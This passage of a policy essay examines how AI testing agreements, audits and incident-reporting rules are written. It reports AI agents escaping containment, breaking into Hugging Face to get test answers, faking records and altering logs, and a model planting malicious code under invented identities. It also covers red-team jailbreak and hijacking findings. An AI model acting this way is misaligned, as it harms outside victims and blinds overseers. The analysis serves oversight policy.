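| Tester's right to publish | Whether a promised report appeared | What the testers decided to leave out |
| Developer's right to edit | Whether the developer could delete findings or only comment | Private requests to soften the wording |
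| Effect of a bad result | Whether the developer had to delay release | Whether the result was bad, unless the testers say so |

### What the terms decide

A developer can easily get around a loose definition of which models an agreement covers. If an agreement covered every "major new model", Anthropic could have argued in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was only a minor update to Mythos 5. A definition based on measured capability would be harder to get around, though outsiders would also need the measurements to tell which models it covered. A duty tied to release doesn't cover unreleased models that developers use internally. Anyone who could read the clause would notice this gap, even without knowing which models fall into it.

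Outside testers have had anywhere from no time to more than 20 working days with a model before its release. They can run standard tests in a few days, and with several weeks they can also design attacks for the particular model, repeat a strange result, and fix faults in their own methods. A longer period costs the developer more because the finished model brings in no revenue until release.

Readers of a test result need to know whether the model's safeguards were on, because a test without them shows what the model can do but not whether the safeguards work. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the test ran without the cyber safeguards that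 Anthropic puts on its generally available models. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Someone who saw only that number might think Anthropic's ordinary products misbehave in a fifth of such tasks. Publishing the settings afterwards prevented that mistake and doesn't seem to have helped any attacker.

It also matters which other agencies see the results. NIST said in May that evaluators from across government could take part in CAISI's tests. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, CAISI would presumably want the flaw fixed, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. Outsiders can't observe that choice, but they could check whether the agreement requires testers to tell the developer everything they find, which would make it harder for an agency to keep a flaw secret.

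Developers can fairly ask to see a draft report before publication, because testers make mistakes and could accidentally reveal a working attack. But a right to comment on the draft is much weaker than a right to delete parts of it. AISI evidently can publish material that embarrasses a developer. It reported the Mythos 5 incident on 4 August, and on 23 October AISI (2026) analysed how failures in the model's alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended) had contributed. Anthropic published its own analysis the same day, which AISI described as independent, though the shared date suggests that they coordinated at least the timing. Anthropic probably had little power to change AISI's text, because the findings were so unflattering, but readers would have to see the agreement's clause on reviewing drafts to be sure.

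NIST has not announced any term under which a bad result delays a release, and such a term may not exist. Suppose testers find, two days before a planned release, that a model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. Unless the agreement requires a delay, the developer may be free to release the model on schedule. If the agreement has no such requirement, a legislator who read it would learn that the testers can only advise. If it does, outsiders would also need to know what the testers found to check whether the developer complied. A one-sentence statement at launch, saying whether the testers had serious concerns that the developer had not resolved, could be enough. It would reveal very little to an attacker, but a developer worried about the statement might stop volunteering its models.

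### What deeper access found in 2025

Access to internal information is perhaps the hardest term for outsiders to value, because it isn't obvious what testers would do with a developer's documents. The best public evidence comes from CAISI and AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the "in-depth model access" that both companies gave it, including tools and details of safeguards that were not public. The companies described the findings in their own posts.

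CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two software flaws. OpenAI at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions take control of the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

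When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it prototypes of those safeguards and versions of the models that would not refuse requests. Anthropic provided versions of its system with protections ranging from none to the full set, along with the scores that its classifiers (programs that detect harmful content) gave each exchange. These scores let a tester see which failed attacks nearly succeeded and build on those attacks. The government teams found a way of disguising harmful requests that worked across many topics, and in response Anthropic redesigned its safeguards rather than blocking that one disguise.

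These accounts come from the companies, and nobody ran the same tests with ordinary access for comparison. Still, it's hard to see how testers with only ordinary access could have found some of these weaknesses so quickly, and inventing an initial misjudgement would not have made OpenAI look better.

The 2025 accounts describe what two developers provided on particular occasions. They don't show that either company had to provide as much for its next model. By the following autumn, AISI could not be sure of seeing a new model before release.

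### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, but only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the original Mythos model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this version had relaxed safeguards. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not given AISI the model before release, although comparable US organisations had received it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. Anthropic gave no public reason for withholding it.

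AISI was well placed to test the new version. In April it had found that a preview of Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Repeating the exercise on Mythos 5.1 would have shown whether that rate had risen.

A possible reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from ONCD, the White House cyber office that later withheld the pre-release framework from Protect Democracy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to secure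 American systems before developers shared the models with partners. That is a reasonable aim if a model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. But a delay is also bad for safety, since AISI has more capacity than CAISI, as Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, pointed out.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the White House. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that neither the administration nor the companies immediately commented. The reversal came 17 days after Politico's story. Publicity may have helped, or British officials may have persuaded their American counterparts in private.

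Outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone had broken an agreement, because they did not know what Anthropic had promised to either government. AISI's access is voluntary, but a voluntary arrangement can still include definite promises. If Anthropic had promised AISI access to every major model before release, it broke that promise on 1 September. If the promise covered only models for the general public, Anthropic kept it, because Mythos 5.1 went to a limited group. The promise may also have had an exception for requests from the US government, or Anthropic may have made no promise at all.

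Anthropic could equally have been keeping a commitment to the US government. Its testing agreement with CAISI might have given the government the first look at each model, perhaps since the unpublished renegotiation, or the pre-release framework might have contained a similar rule. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, interprets the June executive order as anticipating an exclusive preview for the US government before any trusted partner gets access. If the framework made that exclusivity a condition of taking part, ONCD was reminding developers of a rule they had already accepted, and the October reversal was an exception to it. Otherwise, ONCD was making a new request.

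Anthropic may have made a further commitment over the summer. In June, the US temporarily restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model for general use. ITPro reported that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access to end the dispute. An outsider would want to know whether that offer became a written commitment and whether it limited what Anthropic could show other governments.

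The dates don't settle the matter either. Politico's report didn't establish whether ONCD made its request before 1 September, so the request may not explain what happened to Mythos 5.1. An American official said reviewing models first had been the policy "with every new frontier model", yet the British government said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September. Both statements can be true if US agencies had finished with GPT-6 Astra before AISI began. The start dates of the two tests would show whether they had.

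Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked these models to the White House's request. They were already out by the time Politico published its story, so AISI could presumably have used them as an ordinary customer. But it would have lacked time with the models before launch and the kind of inside access it had in 2025. "Withholding a model" can refer to either loss, and the reports don't distinguish between them.

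The British government could have cleared up part of this by publishing a list of the models AISI had tested, but it had already refused to do so. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The technology minister Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such matters because of commercial and security sensitivities, and that AISI aims to publish results where it can.

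The security argument could justify secrecy about what AISI had found. It's harder to see why the fact of access was sensitive, since the models in question were already public and competitors could no longer learn a launch date from the answer. The government was also inconsistent. In September, when AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 had become an embarrassment, a Cabinet Office spokesperson volunteered that the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra. If officials confirm access when it reflects well on them and otherwise cite sensitivities, outsiders will see a misleadingly good record. Requiring AISI to list every model within, say, two weeks of release would remove that choice.

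AISI reported Mythos 5's misconduct on 4 August, and four weeks later Anthropic launched the next version without AISI's testing. Nothing shows that Anthropic was retaliating, and the White House's request is a more likely reason for the decision. But when a developer can drop a tester without explanation, outsiders can't rule out retaliation, and the tester's staff may have that in mind when they draft their next critical report. A clause requiring the developer to give written reasons for withholding a model would help, especially if AISI could publish them.

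Publishing all these terms would not have obliged Anthropic to hand over the model. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. He is right that disclosure can't replace a power to demand access, but it could have shown British legislators how little AISI was entitled to before they needed to know.

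### Whom the US testers report to

In November, the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI had an informal reporting line to the White House. Its sources were two former government officials who would not be named. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had described a more definite plan in October, citing The Information. Under that plan, three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre.

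The published terms should include reporting lines, even if the testing agreement doesn't mention them, because they affect who can hold back a result. Suppose CAISI's scientists conclude that a model is too dangerous to release, while the White House wants an American company to launch before a Chinese competitor. If the scientists report to a White House adviser, a conversation may be enough to suppress the finding, whereas suppressing it at a technical agency with a duty to publish takes some effort and may leave a record. Critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry.

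Cairncross's office, ONCD, asked developers to delay AISI's access. If he also supervises the testers, he will hear early whether a model is dangerous while bargaining with its developer over access. He would have leverage to demand repairs, but he might also be tempted to use the test results in bargaining. Officials might also argue that advice to a president's close advisers deserves more protection under FOIA than an ordinary agency report.

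Closer ties to the White House could also strengthen the centre. Supporters of the change told the Associated Press that it might bring more prominence and money to CAISI, which receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. The centre was already exposed to politics at the Commerce Department. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports.

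The Associated Press compared CAISI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars. That agency also belongs to a department run by a political appointee, but it publishes its crash data and can buy the cars it tests from dealers. CAISI needs the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model, so its independence depends more on the terms it has agreed to with the developer.

It would help to publish who can dismiss the centre's head, who sees a result before the developer does, and who can delay or change a report. Legislators could then ask the right person why a report hadn't appeared. These disclosures would still miss an informal arrangement like the one reported in November. A rule requiring the scientists who ran a test to sign the published findings, and allowing them to attach a dissent, would be harder to get around, though a scientist who fears dismissal may not dissent.

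### The pledge to hire auditors

Private auditors could do some of the testing that a small government centre can't. On 29 September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the signatories. The four-point plan covers internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, staff with enough power to act on problems, independent audits, and review by an independent committee of each company's board. Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but it had no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

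The plan had no dates until 3 December, when the White House posted deadlines on X. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the last item, which says each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review its compliance, so a company could miss that meeting without breaking its commitment.

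The promise to hire an auditor is firmer but almost as easy to satisfy. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 30 December. The auditor could spend two weeks reading the written safety policy for a single model, never use the model, and in 2028 send a report to the company's lawyers, who file it away. None of this would breach the published deadlines.

The missing terms are much the same as those for government testing. One is the scope of the audit, which might cover every model or just the public ones, and might examine the models themselves or only the company's procedures. An auditor who checks only procedures could find that a company followed its release procedure perfectly and still not know whether the model helps people build weapons.

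How much access auditors would get is also unsettled. Around the time of the pledge, the New York Times reported, from internal emails, that OpenAI executives had pressed for faster testing of models, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. An auditor who could only question a model would not learn this. They would need company records and conversations with staff whom the company couldn't punish for talking. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that earlier in September, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to METR, an independent evaluator that had investigated OpenAI. Readers couldn't tell whether METR had received that access without knowing what it was supposed to include.

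The deadlines also don't specify who reads the auditor's report. If only management sees it, the audit may improve the company's conduct but adds little outside scrutiny. A report to the board committee would be better because directors can overrule executives, though they share the company's interest in avoiding bad publicity. Other obvious recipients would be CAISI and, for a summary, the public. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also points out that the auditors have no set date by which they must finish. A developer that releases a new model every few weeks could have released several more by the time anyone reads the audit.

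Companies also hire and pay the auditors who examine their accounts, so payment by the client isn't disqualifying in itself. But securities law determines what a listed company's auditor must examine and when, and shareholders can read the auditor's opinion. AI auditors have no settled standard to apply, which makes it easier for a company to choose a lenient one. Trump gave reporters a different reason for relying on "self-policing": models are very complex and hard for an outsider to get into. The 2025 tests suggest that outsiders can do so when the developer helps.

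A public pledge does give outsiders one possible legal tool, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. That might include a company that advertised an audit it never commissioned. Duball noticed, however, that Trump left out the FTC when he named the agencies that would deal with bad actors. The pledge's vagueness is another obstacle, because it is hard to prove that a company lied about monitoring "model safety" when nobody has defined the term.

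Most of what outsiders need should be in the engagement letter, the contract in which a client and an auditor agree on the work. It would normally set out the scope, the access, the recipients of the report and the due date. Companies could publish these letters after removing technical details that might help attackers, and the White House could have asked them to when it set the deadlines. A journalist could then compare all six letters and see that one auditor may interview engineers while another may read only the documents the company selects. The letters wouldn't show whether an auditor was competent or what a company had hidden from it, but they would make it harder for a company to present a two-week document review as an audit of its models.

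## Terms on reporting incidents

Audits and pre-release tests are scheduled, but a model can fail on any day, and outsiders then depend on the developer to report it. An incident duty is an obligation to report specified failures to a named body within a set time. Its drafters must decide what counts as an incident, who must report it, to whom and how fast, which other agencies or victims should be told, what the public learns, and what happens to a company that fails to report.

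Suppose a developer promises to "inform CAISI promptly of serious incidents". This clause specifies who reports and who receives the report, but little else. The developer could decide that a model's escape wasn't serious because it did no damage, or that reporting it after two months was prompt. CAISI could keep the report to itself. A stricter clause would require the developer to notify CAISI within 72 hours whenever a model gets around a control on its network access, even if the developer never plans to release that model. It would also require CAISI to warn any company whose systems the model had reached. If outsiders could read the clause, they would at least know what the government could expect to be told.

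### Who learned of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped an environment that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the test's answers. About 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

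Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What happened | Who outside OpenAI learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and around then an internal team notices | Apparently nobody |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the message board, and they let the test continue | Apparently nobody |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over a software server, and rebuilds it | JFrog, the maker of the server software, hears of the flaw |
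| 8–13 July | Agents get back online and break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it | The public and law enforcement |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack with its own agents | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first account | The public |
| 23 July | An official says that the president's technology adviser knows | The White House, by this date at the latest |
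| 26 August | OpenAI and outside evaluators publish detailed reports | The public |

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and told the public the next day. This was prompt if the reporting period starts when a company understands what its agents did, but OpenAI took about 55 days if the period starts when staff first see agents on the internet without permission. The agents had already used the exposed login tokens of Hugging Face users on 26 May, although OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the later break-in.

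A duty to report such an escape within 15 days would have produced a report around 10 June, a month before the break-in. The report might not have prevented anything, since OpenAI's own responders knew more than any agency would have and still let the tests run. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the message board at the time. But a reader at CAISI would have had no evaluation to finish, and might have asked why agents were leaving each other notes.

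What the government knew is less clear. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) quotes a White House official about Michael Kratsios's briefing, but not about who briefed him or when, so the information may have come directly from OpenAI or from staff who had read its blog.

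Congress seems to have relied on public accounts. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter released by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). The letter cites OpenAI's blog and news stories for its facts. Ten days later, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), 29 members of Congress asked whether OpenAI had shared information about the incident with law enforcement or any government agency, and what internal rules governed such reports. OpenAI replied on 31 August. Casar (2026) wrote back that the reply named no agency and that OpenAI had not released the logs the members wanted.

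Outsiders cannot establish whether an agreement required OpenAI to notify the federal government or, if one did, whether OpenAI complied. Its testing agreement with CAISI is unpublished, its military contract is public only in redacted form, and officials had not yet finished the pre-release framework. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) announces a notice duty, but that duty concerns significant changes in corporate governance, which would not cover a break-in. OpenAI's new plan for incident response provides for "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate" but doesn't mention notifying a government.

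### What the outside evaluators could examine

OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's premises. They state that OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Every evaluator's report should include a statement like this, because readers otherwise can't judge how a developer's right to edit affected the report.

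The investigation covered only a short period. Greenblatt (2026) says OpenAI set the scope as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local reports that investigators could look at 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out the escapes in May and the events of 19 July, when agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

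At OpenAI's request, the investigators had also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how well it investigated and fixed the failures. They could explain what the agents did but could not say whether OpenAI should have warned somebody sooner, which is what an outsider would most want to know about its reporting.

Reuters later linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local. In November California sued, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). No court has ruled on the allegations yet, but a lawsuit can compel a company to produce records it refused to give Congress.

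### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act places a general duty on developers of the most capable models, who can sign a code of practice that explains how to meet it.

| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Three kinds of actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
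| RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same |

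California's deadline is longer than the others, but its definition of a reportable incident is the bigger problem. A state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why it arguably didn't. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth applies only when a model uses deception against its developer, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

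When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. A month later, as Casar noted, the evaluators reported that agents had faked records of their own actions and tried to alter logs. This much stronger evidence of deception came after the state had said that no report was due. The catastrophic-risk element is still open to argument because nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting law should produce this kind of information, but this one applies only once someone already has it.

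SB 53 requires incident reports to include little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. The reports are exempt from California's public records act, but the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary starting in 2027. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the text on CounselStack, a legal research site. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). One of those summaries might have covered OpenAI's unreleased model, but the public wouldn't know.

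OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The EU code is better suited to this case. OpenAI has signed it, and a first report would have been due on 25 July, five days after 20 July. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. However, the act applies to models on the EU market, so OpenAI could argue that the act doesn't cover a research prototype the company never meant to release. The AI Office keeps such reports confidential, and outsiders can't tell whether it received one.

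### What an agreement could add

A government can set reporting terms in its agreement with a developer without waiting for legislators to amend a definition. It could require a report whenever a model gets past a security control, whether or not anyone is harmed, and could cover models used only internally. It could also define when the reporting period starts. "Discovery" might mean the first alert, the day a responder confirms it, or the day executives accept that their own model was responsible, and in OpenAI's case those days were weeks apart.

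The agreement could also require more informative reports. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders needed to know in July: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long detection took, and whether the developer had seen similar behaviour before. They suggest a simple notice at first and a fuller report after the developer has dealt with the emergency. An agreement could also require the developer to preserve logs and let the recipient inspect them, since officials would otherwise have to accept the company's reconstruction of the incident.

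A broad definition would cover many minor events, because agents misbehave often. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies before it called for developers to log them systematically and investigate the worst more deeply, preferably with independent investigators. If every blocked attempt to reach the internet required a notice within 72 hours, CAISI's small staff would be overwhelmed. The agreement could put minor events into a quarterly log and require quick notice only when a model escapes containment or accesses someone else's systems.

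Agreements also cover only the developers that sign them, and may not be binding even on those. Axios reported that Meta has disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing, but Meta is not among the five developers known to have testing agreements with CAISI. SB 53, by contrast, applies to every developer above its size threshold. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation, while a non-binding memorandum carries no comparable penalty for failing to report an incident.

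Publishing the clause seems unlikely to deter developers. The California Attorney General has already published a signed *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI about the company's restructuring. A federal clause might also spare developers some work, because SB 53 allows the state to recognise federal rules or guidance with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, which developers could then follow instead. Californians would struggle to judge whether a federal standard was equivalent without being able to read it.

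### When the tester causes the incident

AISI, a government body, ran the exercise in which Mythos 5 misbehaved about two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. It was testing seven models when, on 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

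AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. Before publishing its account on 4 August, it told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the model had dealt with. This was quick and candid compared with the handling of the other incidents that summer. But AISI had run the test, investigated it and decided what to publish, and no published agreement required it to do any of this. It planned a review by METR, and in August the two were still working out the review's scope.

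The incident also shows that a reporting duty that applies only to developers can miss incidents that happen while someone else is testing the model. SB 53's fourth category applies only when a model deceives its own developer. Mythos 5 deceived a stranger while a British government agency was operating it, so the law probably wouldn't have required a report even if it had happened in California.

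Private testers have the same problem. Anthropic traced four incidents to cybersecurity evaluations built by a single partner. Claude was told in these tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. OpenAI's outside evaluator, Irregular, identified another case involving a misconfigured test, according to the letter from Casar's office.

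An agreement should therefore require whoever runs the test to file the first report. If CAISI or AISI normally receives incident reports, it shouldn't be the only recipient of a report about itself. A copy could go to the national cybersecurity agency or an inspector, and to a legislative committee. The tester should also have to warn the people affected, since the developer may not know who they are.

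Both sides need the records as well, because each has a reason to blame the other. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the intended scope as the only way to solve the task. That suggests the tester was at fault, but the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly. A developer that couldn't see the transcripts would have trouble fixing its model, and a tester that controlled them could publish only the runs that made its setup look sensible. The agreement should give the developer the transcripts and let each side publish its own analysis, as AISI and Anthropic did in October.

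It should also settle whether the developer or the British government pays for cleaning up. Otherwise, each may expect the other to pay an open-source maintainer who has spent a weekend removing malicious code.

### The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse

The US government has a new channel for some of this information. On 14 July, the day after the break-in at Hugging Face ended, the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 had called for. According to the press release, GOLD EAGLE was already collecting flaws from across industry and ranking them by urgency. Participation is voluntary. Protect Democracy pointed out in its FOIA complaint that the White House named no participating company, no terms and no legal authority.

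Reporting a software flaw is different from reporting the incident in which it was exploited. OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws in JFrog's software, and a clearinghouse told of those flaws could have warned JFrog's other customers. An incident report would also have shown that the agents were coordinating and had already been online. Outsiders can't tell whether GOLD EAGLE's terms cover more than the flaw itself, or how quickly a company must report it.

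They also can't tell what happens to a submission, including how soon the software's maker hears of the flaw. If published terms required notifying the maker within three days, a software company that learned of a flaw from its customers a month after a developer submitted it could show that someone had broken the rule. Publishing the deadline wouldn't help attackers, because the description of the flaw would stay secret.

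The legal protections are another reason to publish the terms. GOLD EAGLE apparently depends on the 2015 cybersecurity act, which shields companies from liability for sharing threat information and restricts how regulators can use what they share. A senior official said that without these protections "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and another lapse could suddenly reduce the number of reports. A company might also report an embarrassing incident through GOLD EAGLE to try to keep it from regulators. The terms should say that a submission doesn't replace any duty to report the incident elsewhere.

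### Confidential reports under a public duty

Publicity can discourage reporting. OpenAI described the break-in in unusual detail, and California sued it less than three months later. Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting is voluntary, the companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. But Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents in the weeks after OpenAI's announcement, perhaps because disclosure is less embarrassing when another company has already done it.

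In 1975 the US aviation regulator invited pilots to report hazards, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports the following year. It removes identifying details before sharing a report. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, though not if it involved a crime or an accident. These rules are public, and NASA publishes a searchable database of the anonymised reports.

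So the rules can be public while individual reports stay confidential, and a developer can't cite the need for candour as a reason not to publish an incident clause. But confidentiality in aviation has limits. When an aircraft crashes, the operator must immediately notify federal accident investigators, who publish their findings and name the airline. The break-in at Hugging Face is more like an accident than a near miss, because OpenAI's agents entered the systems of an uninvolved company. It would be reasonable to keep the escape in May confidential for a while, but to require publication once an outsider has been harmed.

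Anonymity is also harder to preserve in AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies build frontier models. Readers could identify the company from an entry about "a developer whose agents attacked a model-sharing platform." Delaying publication would work better than removing names, and the recipient could withhold technical details until the developer had fixed the flaw.

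If reports were completely confidential, outsiders couldn't tell whether developers were obeying the rule. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state could publish each quarter how many reports each developer had sent and how long after discovery they arrived. If OpenAI's entry for April to June had been zero, a journalist who later learned about the German website could have asked whether OpenAI had broken the rule or the rule didn't cover the incident. Publishing these figures might still discourage some reports, since a developer with a high count would look worse than one with poor monitoring. An explanation beside the figures would help, but it probably wouldn't be enough to protect a company that reported honestly from bad press.

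### Employees who talk to evaluators

Employees of AI developers may have less freedom to report incidents than pilots, who can write to NASA without asking their airline. A dispute at OpenAI shows why this matters. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

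The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Either side could be right, or both could be partly right. A company that lets outsiders into its systems has good reason to control what confidential material leaves, and an employee whose job is to deal with METR could still break a legitimate rule about how to do it. To judge, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. But a colleague deciding whether to tell METR about an escaped agent doesn't know these things either, and may now keep quiet.

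California law gives that colleague only limited protection. SB 53 covers certain safety staff who report concerns about catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority or managers with the power to act, but it doesn't cover reports to a private organisation such as METR. An access agreement could fill this gap by stating which employees may speak to the evaluator, on what subjects and through which channel, and by forbidding the developer to punish anyone who keeps to those terms. If OpenAI and METR had published such a clause before July, the researchers would have known the limits, and the public could have checked OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing them against the clause.

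## Terms on permitted uses and model safeguards

A testing agreement covers what a model can do, but a supply contract must also settle what the customer may do with the model and who can loosen its safeguards. The Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are the best available test of what disclosing such terms achieves, because parts of them have become public in two ways. OpenAI voluntarily published some clauses in February 2026, and in September The Intercept reported on the 400-odd pages it had obtained through a FOIA lawsuit.

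### The clauses OpenAI published

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts within 180 days. According to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), this wording effectively removes every supplier restriction that goes beyond the law's requirements. Hegseth's memo also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which could cover a model's built-in refusals as well as contract terms.

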